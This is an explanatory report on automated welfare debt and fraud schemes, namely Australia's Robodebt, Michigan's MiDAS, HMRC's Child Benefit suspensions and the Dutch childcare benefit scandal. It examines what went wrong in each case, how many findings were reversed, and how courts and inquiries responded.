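The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal decisions, ruled on 8 March 2017 that income averaging alone was not enough evidence for a debt, and it set aside other Robodebts for the same reason. Human Services complied with the tribunal's orders in those cases but continued to average other people's income.

The law required officials to take due account of tribunal decisions when they applied policy. If Human Services thought the rulings were wrong, it should have referred them to Social Services, which could have considered an appeal to the tribunal's higher level. Human Services did not appeal the March ruling, and the manager of its appeals branch later accepted that this amounted to admitting the ruling was correct. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily find out that people like them had won.

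The same manager told the Commission that she had never read the March ruling. She explained that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is reasonable in general, but her branch had already identified this ruling. It was on a list of Robodebt cases that she sent to the department's chief lawyer in May 2017, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal.

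The Canberra Times reports that 114 other tribunal decisions accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. The Commission found that these were made without considering the relevant legislation, but an official who knew of them might honestly have thought the law was unsettled. That doubt would have been a good reason to appeal and get a clear answer.

### What ministers did

In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services, explaining that averaging was producing wrong debts. Tudge made the system easier to use and had the department add the manual step, but did not change the averaging or the burden of proof. The Commission accepted that he felt bound by Cabinet's decision, but pointed out that he could still have raised the problem with a more senior minister.

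Tudge's office also used the press against people who complained, including by releasing information about them. The Commission called this an abuse of power. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families partly blamed the scheme, yet he did not order a full review.

Later ministers could rely on the Ombudsman's report. The department told Michael Keenan, who took over in December 2017, that the scheme's legal basis was "sound". Stuart Robert, the minister in 2019, defended the accuracy of the debts in interviews and told the Commission that ministers have a duty to support Cabinet decisions. The Commission replied that such a duty does not require ministers to make statements they have good reason to think are untrue.

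### What officials knew and did not act on

Officials also received several warnings that the public did not hear about at the time, or that went no further than the department.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed the secretary of Human Services about the scheme's problems | The secretary did not engage with her concerns |
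| January 2017 | The acting secretary asked for legal advice on averaging | The secretary had staff stop work on it |
| June 2017 | The consultants PwC had almost finished a critical report | The secretary decided that PwC should not deliver it |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, criticised the scheme at a legal conference | The chief lawyer sent the secretary a summary that evening, but nobody sought outside advice |
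| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Social Services paid the bill and left the advice as a draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion | Five weeks passed before the minister heard about it |

Some people did not know the scheme was unlawful. Most of the Cabinet could not tell from the 2015 proposal that it involved averaging. The Commission considered that Marise Payne, then minister for Human Services, was entitled to trust the proposal. The secretary who took over Human Services in 2017 asked her chief lawyer more than once whether the scheme was lawful and, by her own account, was told that it was.

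Some recipients had been overpaid, but nobody knew how many of the debts were real because Human Services had not collected the payslips that would have shown who was overpaid and by how much. That lack of information did not justify continuing the scheme. From early 2017 the people running it knew that income averaging gave wrong results and that the scheme's legality was in serious doubt. But they had no authoritative ruling against it, and several of them deliberately avoided asking for one.

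### How the courts ended it

In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. The government's solicitors advised that averaging could not prove the debt. Human Services recalculated it from other evidence, hoping that if she owed nothing, the case would end without a ruling.

Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. The government again tried to avoid a ruling, but after the Solicitor-General's advice in September its lawyers said it had no arguable defence. On 19 November 2019 Robert announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaged tax data alone. The government then settled with Amato and agreed to a court declaration that such data could not establish a debt, so the court never heard a full argument about whether Robodebt was lawful.

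Recipients started a class action, *Prygodicz*, named after the lead applicant, on the day of Robert's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the part of the case about money it had wrongly collected. The government agreed to refund that money and to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It had recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 people. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a further $112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest for some group members, including legal costs.

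### Settlements and corruption findings up to 2026

The Royal Commission published thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two recipients used them to seek permission to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to argue misfeasance in public office, which means officials knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and harmed people as a result. The government agreed to a new settlement before the court heard the appeal.

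Justice Beach approved the settlement in June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million, including up to $475 million in compensation. People can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. If the debts helped to cause a person's death, close relatives and partners who suffered a psychiatric illness can also claim. Beach thought the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017 onwards, but the parties settled, so no court has found that any official committed it.

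The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is about the sum of the $1.763 billion in unlawful debts and the two settlements, which total about $660 million. If the figure was calculated that way, most of it is money the government had no right to claim, and the real loss to the budget is smaller. The $660 million does not include the cost of running the scheme, the inquiries and the refunds.

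The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying the inquiry had already fully examined their conduct (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). It opened an investigation in April 2025. On 11 March 2026, it announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026).

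The two were Withnell, for misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 proposal, and Wilson, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading. The Royal Commission was harsher on him, but the NACC was answering a narrower question.

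### Would a human in the loop have prevented it?

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as writing that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Still, the scheme's history suggests that having a person approve every debt would not have made Robodebt harmless, because staff were involved at the start and again after February 2017.

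In 2015, staff ran the reviews manually and still averaged people's income when they got no answer. Human Services used averaging far more that year than ever before. Those debts were as unlawful as the later ones, because the *Amato* declaration is about what can prove a debt, and it doesn't matter whether a person or a program did the averaging.

Adding the manual step in 2017 may have helped. About 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt once the review was complete, compared with about 52% under the next version. But the department had also suspended averaging for some people and made it easier to speak to someone, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the manual step. More than half of the debts still relied on averaging.

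A reviewer who opened Leo's file would have seen a yearly total and no reply. Taylor had noticed this problem by early 2016 and complained to her managers that the process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. Before 2015, people's main protection was that an officer had to get the pay records. Human Services could have brought that work back, but then it could not have reviewed hundreds of thousands of cases, and the promised savings would have disappeared.

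The Commission was also right about the harm because the online system removed a limit on how many people a bad rule could affect. When the department needed an officer for every file, it could apply such a rule only to as many people as its officers had time for.

### What the Commission recommended

The Commission made four recommendations on data matching and automation:

- The government should get legal advice on the whole exchange of data between the tax office and the welfare agency.
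- Both agencies should review how they run joint matching programmes. They should document every step and make sure that each programme's protocol complies with the law.
- The government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. People should have a clear way to challenge a decision, agencies should explain on their websites how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms.
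- The government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

Under the last two recommendations, the government need only "consider" a change, so it could accept them without promising to make one. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that it accepted the one on legislation in those terms. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against Robodebts as a tribunal member, is fairly positive about what the later reforms do for individual rights, but thinks they do little about the deeper reasons why governments build such schemes.

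Opening the rules to experts is a good idea, but it might not have changed much here, because welfare groups had worked out what the program was doing within months of its launch. Some of the more routine recommendations address what went wrong more directly. They include requiring budget proposals to state whether they need a change in the law, with any legal advice on that point, and requiring the Ombudsman to keep a log of communications with the agency under investigation. The NACC says the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and dealing with the Ombudsman.

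Another recommendation would require officials to have draft legal advice finalised within three months or record why they had not. Under that rule, Social Services would have had to decide what to do with the Clayton Utz draft by mid-November 2018, a year before the averaging stopped. The department could still have left the draft unfinished, but someone would have had to sign a written reason for doing so.

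## Can notice and appeal correct a false match?

Joan Petrie knows which day she left the school kitchen, which an official can't determine from the matched records alone. So it makes sense for an agency to tell her what it suspects and wait for her answer. Robodebt's designers used that reasoning to move the burden of proof onto recipients. The arrangement can work only if the letter reaches Joan and she can tell from it what she has to disprove. The agency also has to decide what to conclude if she doesn't reply.

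Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency concluded that people who did not reply had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to make these findings without human review.

### From a discrepancy to a seized tax refund

Five of the people accused later sued officials and companies involved in MiDAS, in a case known as *Cahoo*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes how the system handled a claim:

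1. Flag. MiDAS compared what employers reported with what claimants had reported and flagged any discrepancy.
2. Questionnaire. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice form. She had 14 days to answer on paper, or 10 if she had chosen to deal with the agency online.
3. Determination. If she missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. If she answered, certain choices led to the same result, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
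4. Bill. MiDAS demanded the overpaid benefit and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. Seizure. If she did not appeal within 30 days or pay, MiDAS had the state and federal tax authorities hand over her tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. Agency staff who decided cases themselves had little room to assess it either, because they followed the same decision rules. Two companies that worked on MiDAS argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five plaintiffs' cases. The District Court thought this was irrelevant because, whether a person or MiDAS applied them, the rules required a finding of fraud against anyone who did not answer.

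One of those companies, the consultancy CSG, had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions and an examiner make them. Under that advice, an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval. CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Both recommendations would have given examiners reasons not to overrule the system.

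### Averaged wages and reopened claims

Some of the discrepancies were not real. Michigan employers reported wages by the quarter, but claimants reported them by the week. On CSG's recommendation, the agency spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better figures. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, MiDAS automatically found fraud if a claimant earned wages during a quarter and reported no income for any week of it.

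According to the agency, Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in the spring of 2014. Dividing a quarterly total of about $9,535 by 13 gives that figure. The agency sought repayment of $362 in benefits for each week, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824. Averaging of this kind also produced the false debt of Leo Marsh, the invented claimant.

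The agency also used MiDAS on claims made before the system existed. Hyon Pak had answered three of the agency's questionnaires by hand in September 2012. He ignored two more because he believed they were duplicates. In December 2014 an employee typed his old answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases against him. About four hours later, the system decided the cases against him and closed them. The agency eventually reversed the findings.

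Kohl, a law professor who has represented people accused by MiDAS, writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the system issued findings on claims from as far back as 2007. The Michigan League for Public Policy (2020), in a court brief supporting the claimants, complained that the agency could take six years to allege fraud while the accused had 30 days to respond.

### Why so few people answered

The agency's earlier form had set out the facts behind the suspicion and warned that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud. The questionnaire it wrote for MiDAS did neither, although CSG had advised the agency to make the accusation clearer. The later notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid someone, for example because she had resigned from her job, but not why it thought she had lied. They mentioned the right to appeal within 30 days, but not that the agency could accept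 a late appeal for good cause.

In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021), the same judge held that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. Michigan's Auditor General had reached a similar view in April 2016. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the auditors wanted the agency to explain its accusations better and gather more information before making them. The inadequate notices in 2014 had kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

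Many people never saw the notices. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped drawing benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later it found her guilty of fraud and billed her $34,475. She admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

The agency had a fair argument, because claimants had agreed to check their accounts and keep their addresses up to date. Somebody had opened Pak's account on the day the agency posted its findings, and the court dismissed his claim. Cole and another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, later admitted fraud when they reached agreements with the agency during their bankruptcies. But someone who has been back at work for a year has little reason to read messages from an unemployment office, and the agency could easily have allowed for that.

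The agency's actions are harder to excuse when it knew that a letter had not arrived. In November 2014 the post office returned a questionnaire that the agency had sent to Michelle Davison. She telephoned in December about another matter and gave her new address, but the agency never sent the questionnaire again. In January it found that she had committed fraud. Davison says she learned of this only when the agency took her tax refund. She appealed late and won in May 2017. The Michigan League for Public Policy describes a man named Taylor, whose late appeal the agency refused even though the post office had returned its notices to him as undeliverable.

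People who called about a debt could reach a person, but that person could not help them. The manager of the collections unit testified that she had no power to stop collection. When callers asked about the finding or an appeal, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

### How many findings were wrong?

Michigan Public's *State review* reported in 2016 that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and had been wrong in 93% of those reviewed, which is the most quoted figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 22,427 cases that it believed the computer had decided alone, and reversed 20,965 of them. It then turned to about 30,000 others in which staff had become involved after the computer raised the suspicion, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud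 identified by computer* (2017).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454 of those (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). It published its final count that August (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The groups in the table overlap because the final count includes cases from the earlier groups. The agency gave only percentages for the final count, so the numbers of reversals in that count are approximate.

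| Cases reviewed | Number | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Staff involved, progress by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Decided by computer, final count | 40,195 | 34,200 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | 9,900 | 44% |
| All cases without an appeal, final count | 62,784 | 44,100 | 70% |

The 93% therefore applies only to the first batch, not to everyone MiDAS accused. Kohl and others apply it to the full total of more than 60,000, for which the right figure is 70%. The number of cases the agency classed as decided by computer also rose from 22,427 to 40,195. The agency must have found more of them, or realised that staff had done less than it first thought.

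A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The comparison of records may have been right about the overpayment, but the program then accused these people of fraud without evidence. With the maximum penalty for fraud, somebody who owed $1,000 by mistake got a bill for $5,000.

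The cases with staff involvement went wrong for a different reason. In 72% of the 6,872 reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed that practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often did not do. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency could not show it.

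Findings that staff had worked on survived review nearly four times as often as those the computer made alone (56% against 15%). Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. Separate experiments have tested how well caseworkers review such findings.

### The penalty fund and the lawsuits

Penalties and interest went into a state fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Michigan Public reported that the legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget. The state profited from findings that nobody contested, although some of the money came from people who had committed fraud, and the fund's growth does not prove that officials kept MiDAS running for the income. By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million. The sum is small relative to the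 number of reversals, partly because the agency had not yet collected anything from many of the people it accused.

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after its staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. She still defended the practice in September, when the Department of Labor told her that federal rules required a full investigation by a person, and she replied that her staff could find no such limit. In 2017 the state settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda*, by agreeing to suspend collection and review the findings. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

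Compensation took longer. *Bauserman*, a class action in state court, began in 2015. The claimants argued that the agency had taken their money without due process (fair notice and a chance to be heard), and Michigan's Court of Appeals agreed that people could seek damages for this under the state constitution. Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024) reports that a judge approved a settlement of about $20 million for more than 3,000 people in January 2024. That averages less than $7,000 each. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes losses that a refund could not repair, including foreclosed homes, repossessed cars and failed credit checks.

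*Cahoo*, the federal case, had the opposite outcome. The district judge had refused to protect two senior officials from the claim, but Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, wrote for the appeals court that the officials were entitled to judgment. By then the court had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and only four plaintiffs remained. The state had offered them several procedural protections before it took away any benefit, and they had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law. That standard is hard for plaintiffs to meet, and officials can win under it even if the procedure was unfair. The ruling means that officials may owe nothing to people whose state sent them a notice that a judge has called inadequate.

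### Britain's Child Benefit suspensions

In 2025, flight records prompted HMRC, Britain's tax authority, to open 23,794 enquiries into Child Benefit claims. It suspended each family's payments when it opened the enquiry, then gave the claimant a month to prove that she lived in the country. HMRC also ruled against people who did not reply, ending their claims, though it did not call them fraudsters or add a fourfold penalty.

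Claimants in that exercise found out quickly because their payments stopped. The National Audit Office counted 132 calls about it in the week of 15 September and 3,205 in the week of 27 October. Many of the people accused through MiDAS were no longer drawing benefits, so they had no missing payment to alert them.

Proving residence was hard work. Claimants who had flown to most European countries got a 14-page form with 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot. HMRC believes these claimants were the majority but could not say how many there were. It asked people for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a doctor's letter. A mother who had cancelled her holiday would have had no return ticket to send. HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families and had not asked its own customer service specialists to look at the letters.

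The official count of eligible families changed several times. In January 2026, Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gave a figure equal to 71% of the total. HMRC then checked its data again. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), from March, puts the number of people who had received the benefit incorrectly at 9,600, or 40%. The auditors' figures for April are the most detailed:

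| Outcome | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, confirmed by an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
| Removed after a check of payroll records | 5,327 | 22% |
| Ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |

The first two rows total 14,156 people, or 59%. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, the press notice for the same report, gives "over 8000" eligible claimants, apparently leaving out those in the second row.

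The people in that row did not have to prove anything, because the restored payroll check cleared them. Staff had agreed to drop that check at a workshop in May 2025, and no senior official was responsible for approving the change. Other claimants got their money back after HMRC began to accept their word by telephone. Notice helped reveal the problem, but much of the correction came from HMRC changing what it asked for.

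It was also slow for some families. HMRC had finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long, on average, people had gone without payment.

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with a different process. It now checks payroll records before contacting anyone, and its travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payment, and another month before it decides whether to end the claim. Families who never reply still lose the benefit, but only after two letters. Claimants need two kinds of evidence instead of four, and have been able to send it online since April. HMRC opened only 50 cases a week at first, then 100, and had a separate team check each one. It also rang and texted people to follow up its letters.

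The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, has since opened an inquiry titled *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026). The committee invited evidence until July.

### What appeals and complaints can measure

HMRC told the auditors that complaints had stayed low and that it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people, or about one in every 280 eligible claimants whose payments it had suspended. Complaints about its Child Benefit checks did not rise in October, but telephone calls did. A parent who gets the money back by ringing a helpline may never write to complain.

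Appeals similarly undercount errors. Michigan resolved 4,955 of its MiDAS fraud cases through appeals, and nobody appealed in another 62,784. Counting every appeal as a proven error would have given an error rate of about 7%. The review then reversed about 44,000 of the findings that nobody had appealed, roughly nine for every case resolved through an appeal.

The success rate of appeals can mislead in the other direction. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the state auditor found in February 2016 that judges had upheld 8% of the fraud findings that came before them and had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92%. This doesn't mean that 92% of all the findings were wrong, because a case that a judge sends back is undecided, and people with a good answer are probably more likely to appeal. The agency reversed 70% of the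 findings that were not appealed.

An invented example shows how little the success rate reveals. An agency makes 1,000 findings. Forty-eight people appeal, and 40 of them win, which is a success rate of 83%. Even if the judges are always right, the true error rate depends on the 952 cases they never see:

| Wrong findings among the 952 | All wrong findings | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4% |
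| 160 | 200 | 20% |
| 952 | 992 | 99% |

The agency can also affect which cases reach a judge. In August 2015 Michigan's agency withdrew about 8,500 fraud cases from the appeal system to review them itself, according to The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*. A spokesperson later said it had upheld only 8% of those it had reviewed. Withdrawing a bad case helps the person accused, but it also keeps a loss for the agency out of the tribunal's figures. The Detroit Free Press' *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency* reports that the agency's managers complained repeatedly about judges who criticised MiDAS. One judge said he had ended up on a "hit list" and could no longer hear fraud cases.

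An agency has to re-examine a random sample of its findings, including those about people who never appealed, to estimate how many are wrong. It also needs reviewers who will question the rule as well as the calculation. Judges do not always question the rule. In the Dutch childcare benefit cases, the courts accepted the tax authority's harsh reading of the law for years, and parents who appealed in time still lost.

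## Why did officials and courts fail to protect Dutch families?

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance. It covers a share of their nursery or childminder bill, and they pay the rest. The poorest families receive the largest share, so they owe the most if they have to pay it back. Toeslagen ("benefits"), a branch of the tax authority, pays about 583,000 households, checks their claims and recovers overpayments. The Ministry of Social Affairs sets the rules.

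People took part at every stage of the scandal. Caseworkers read the documents, other officials decided objections, and judges heard appeals. In November 2020 a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that parents had not stood a chance for years, and blamed legislators and judges as well as the tax authority.

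The trouble began with the law, which did not let Toeslagen depart from the rules in cases of hardship. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for benefit cases, recommended allowing this. The government refused because it wanted Toeslagen to work like a machine and thought exceptions would slow it down. In 2013 the press reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and healthcare benefits using false addresses. Toeslagen then got €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it earned the money back each year by reducing undue payments. Its directors ran it to meet that target until 2019.

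### How Toeslagen chose families to check

From 2013 Toeslagen used a self-learning risk model to pick individual claims. The data protection authority investigated it and published its findings in 2020. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the model worked like this:

1. Training. Toeslagen gave the model examples of correct and incorrect applications.
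2. Scorecard. The training produced a list of several dozen indicators, each with its own points. One was the distance between the family's home and the childcare.
3. Score. The program added up the points for each application or change, and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. Selection. Caseworkers checked the claims with the highest scores. Toeslagen said that in principle this meant everything above 0.8.

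Caseworkers knew that the model had picked a claim but could not see which indicators had raised its score, so they had no particular fact to check. A high score could delay a payment, and the caseworker would often ask the parent for documents, but the score did not create a debt.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, but never enough to make it high by itself. Toeslagen says it used this indicator from 2013, and there are records of its use from March 2016 to October 2018, when Toeslagen dropped it because it no longer helped to predict errors. The data protection authority found the indicator discriminatory. Foreigners need lawful residence to claim, but Toeslagen could have built an indicator for that instead. The authority did not find enough evidence to call the practice racial discrimination.

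The best-known cases came from group investigations. In 2013 the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to catch people who organised fraud. The team looked mostly at childcare agencies. A case might start with a tip from the police, or with logins to several parents' accounts from one internet address. Staff then ran a query that combined each parent's income, address, children, bank accounts, benefits and nationality in one spreadsheet. Officials decided what to do next at a fortnightly meeting, without any fixed policy.

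Staff could use a tip to investigate far more people than it concerned. In one case, the tax authority had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people. The returns had been sent from an address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. In January 2014, Toeslagen responded by retrieving the records of all 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit who had Ghanaian nationality. Its own analysts found no link between nationality and misuse.

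When the team suspected an agency, Toeslagen could stop benefits for all the agency's customers before examining any of them. Officials called this the "80/20" approach, meaning that 80% of the parents were in the wrong. The Tweede Kamer committee found no figures to support the ratio. Even if the ratio had been right, about 57 of the 287 parents in CAF 11, the most notorious case, would have been innocent. In that case the investigators had consulted prosecutors and concluded that the agency had not committed fraud, but Toeslagen pursued the parents anyway.

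The tax authority also kept a fraud list, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening. Between November 2013 and February 2020, officials used it to record proven fraud, suspicions and requests for information from other agencies. It held entries on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses. Staff consulted the list when they assessed tax returns and benefit claims and when they built risk models, so an unproven suspicion could count against someone more than once. The list covered taxes as well as benefits, so its size is not a count of the families in this scandal. Blacklists were outside the remit of the 2020 inquiry.

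In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million, mainly for misusing nationality data and for keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationality. In April 2022 it imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, for the fraud list. The tax authority had no legal basis for the list, and some of the data in it were wrong, according to *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a timeline of privacy fines by the law firm Holla.

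### How a small defect cost a whole year's benefit

Parents had to prove that they had paid the full cost of their childcare, including their own share. If part of that share or a signature was missing, Toeslagen could cancel the whole year's benefit and demand it back. Most parents had already spent the money on childcare. One woman had paid €11,775.56 of her €11,891.00 bill for 2013. Toeslagen decided that she had been entitled to nothing because she was €115.44, or about 1%, short.

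Noor Visser, an invented mother on a low income, has a childcare bill of €12,000 for the year. The state pays 90%, or €10,800, which leaves her to pay €1,200. She pays only €900 of that because she falls behind in the autumn.

- All or nothing: Noor has not paid the full cost, so her benefit is nil and she owes €10,800.
- In proportion: she can show that €11,700 of the bill has reached the agency. Her benefit is 90% of that, or €10,530, and she owes €270.

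The debt under the strict rule is 40 times as large. In *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* (2020), the former head of the tax authority acknowledged that real recoveries sometimes ran to tens of thousands of euros and pushed families into poverty.

No statute spelled out the all-or-nothing rule. In 2009 Toeslagen asked the government's lawyer whether it could set the benefit at nil when a parent had not paid her share. The lawyer replied that it should judge each case individually and that the law left room for a lower, proportionate benefit. He also called the strict approach arguable. Toeslagen chose the strict approach because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and it defended that approach in court.

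### Why the judges agreed

Zijlstra, a law professor, analysed the Council of State's rulings for the Tweede Kamer committee. His paper helps show where the judges had a choice. Recovering a benefit involved deciding how much the parent was entitled to and how much of the advance she had to return. Article 26 of the general benefits act made her liable for the whole difference between the advance and her entitlement, but it did not determine the entitlement itself.

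The judges read the childcare act as strictly as Toeslagen did. They held that a parent who had not paid the full cost was entitled to nothing, so Article 26 made the entire advance a debt. They justified the demand for prompt and complete payment by the need to control public money and by Toeslagen's interest in settling each year's claims soon after the year ended.

In June 2016 the Council of State ruled in the case of a woman who had paid part of her costs in 2009, 2010 and 2011 and wanted a corresponding share of the benefit. She relied on the principle of proportionality, under which the harm a decision does must not be excessive for its purpose. Toeslagen told the judges that the law left no room for this. It opposed even a threshold, such as accepting claims from parents who had paid 95%, arguing that any figure would be arbitrary and that parents might exploit it. The judges held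 that the statute ruled out any weighing of interests, and she had to repay the benefit for all three years.

The judges made some exceptions. In March 2017 they held that a parent whose benefit Toeslagen had improperly stopped mid-year had to prove her payments only up to that point. In April 2019 they overturned the decision about the missing €115.44. On 23 October 2019 they abandoned the all-or-nothing approach. Because the childcare act ties the amount of benefit to the cost of childcare, they now inferred that Toeslagen could award a benefit for the part of the cost that a parent had paid. Toeslagen also had to weigh the consequences for the parent.

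Parliament had not changed the rules in the meantime, so the judges could have adopted this reading years earlier. In 2021 they reviewed their rulings and concluded that they had kept to the strict reading for too long.

The courts' rulings had also discouraged officials from being lenient. In 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted to let parents in one group case simply pay the missing share. After the Council of State upheld a full recovery in another case on 19 December, his officials advised him that the law no longer gave him a choice, and he accepted this. Toeslagen had asked the courts to approve a policy it had chosen, and then treated their approval as an obligation. Ministers could still have proposed an amendment, but officials never gave them a concrete one.

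### What it meant to be treated as a fraudster

In the group investigations, staff assumed from the start that the parents were probably dishonest. The team's weekly reports show that staff thought parents were unlikely to be able to prove their claims. Parents who objected waited far too long for an answer, and the official who answered was not independent enough of the one who had made the decision.

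Suspicion also changed how parents had to repay. Parents could normally ask for a payment plan based on what they could afford. After two years the tax authority stopped collecting the remaining debt, though for another three years it could deduct it from their benefits and tax refunds. Parents whom officials judged guilty of "intent or gross negligence" could not get such a plan. They had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and if they failed, the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

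Officials applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later examined a sample and found the label unjustified in 94% of cases by current standards. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record or explain their reasons, so it does not show that 94% of the people were honest. But some reasons were weak. A common one was that a parent had been late in reporting that childcare had ended. Often no second official had looked at the decision. In February 2016 a memo proposed giving the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. The committee could not establish what happened to the proposal.

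### How much each cause explains

Noor's case can be used to compare the recovery rule with the fraud label. Suppose she can afford €40 a month.

| Recovery rule | Payment terms | Debt | Paid within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Fraud label, €450 a month | €10,800 | €10,800 |
| All or nothing | Personal plan, €40 a month | €10,800 | €960 |
| In proportion | Fraud label, €11.25 a month | €270 | €270 |
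| In proportion | Personal plan, €40 a month | €270 | €270 |

The recovery rule matters most for a parent with a small defect in her paperwork, because the label would have cost her very little without it. The label made the heavy debt she owed under that rule impossible to pay.

Treating parents as fraudsters did harm of its own, though. A proportionate rule would not have helped a parent whose caseworker refused to believe her evidence, because she could not have proved that she had paid anything. Nor would it have stopped Toeslagen from cutting off all of an agency's customers without warning.

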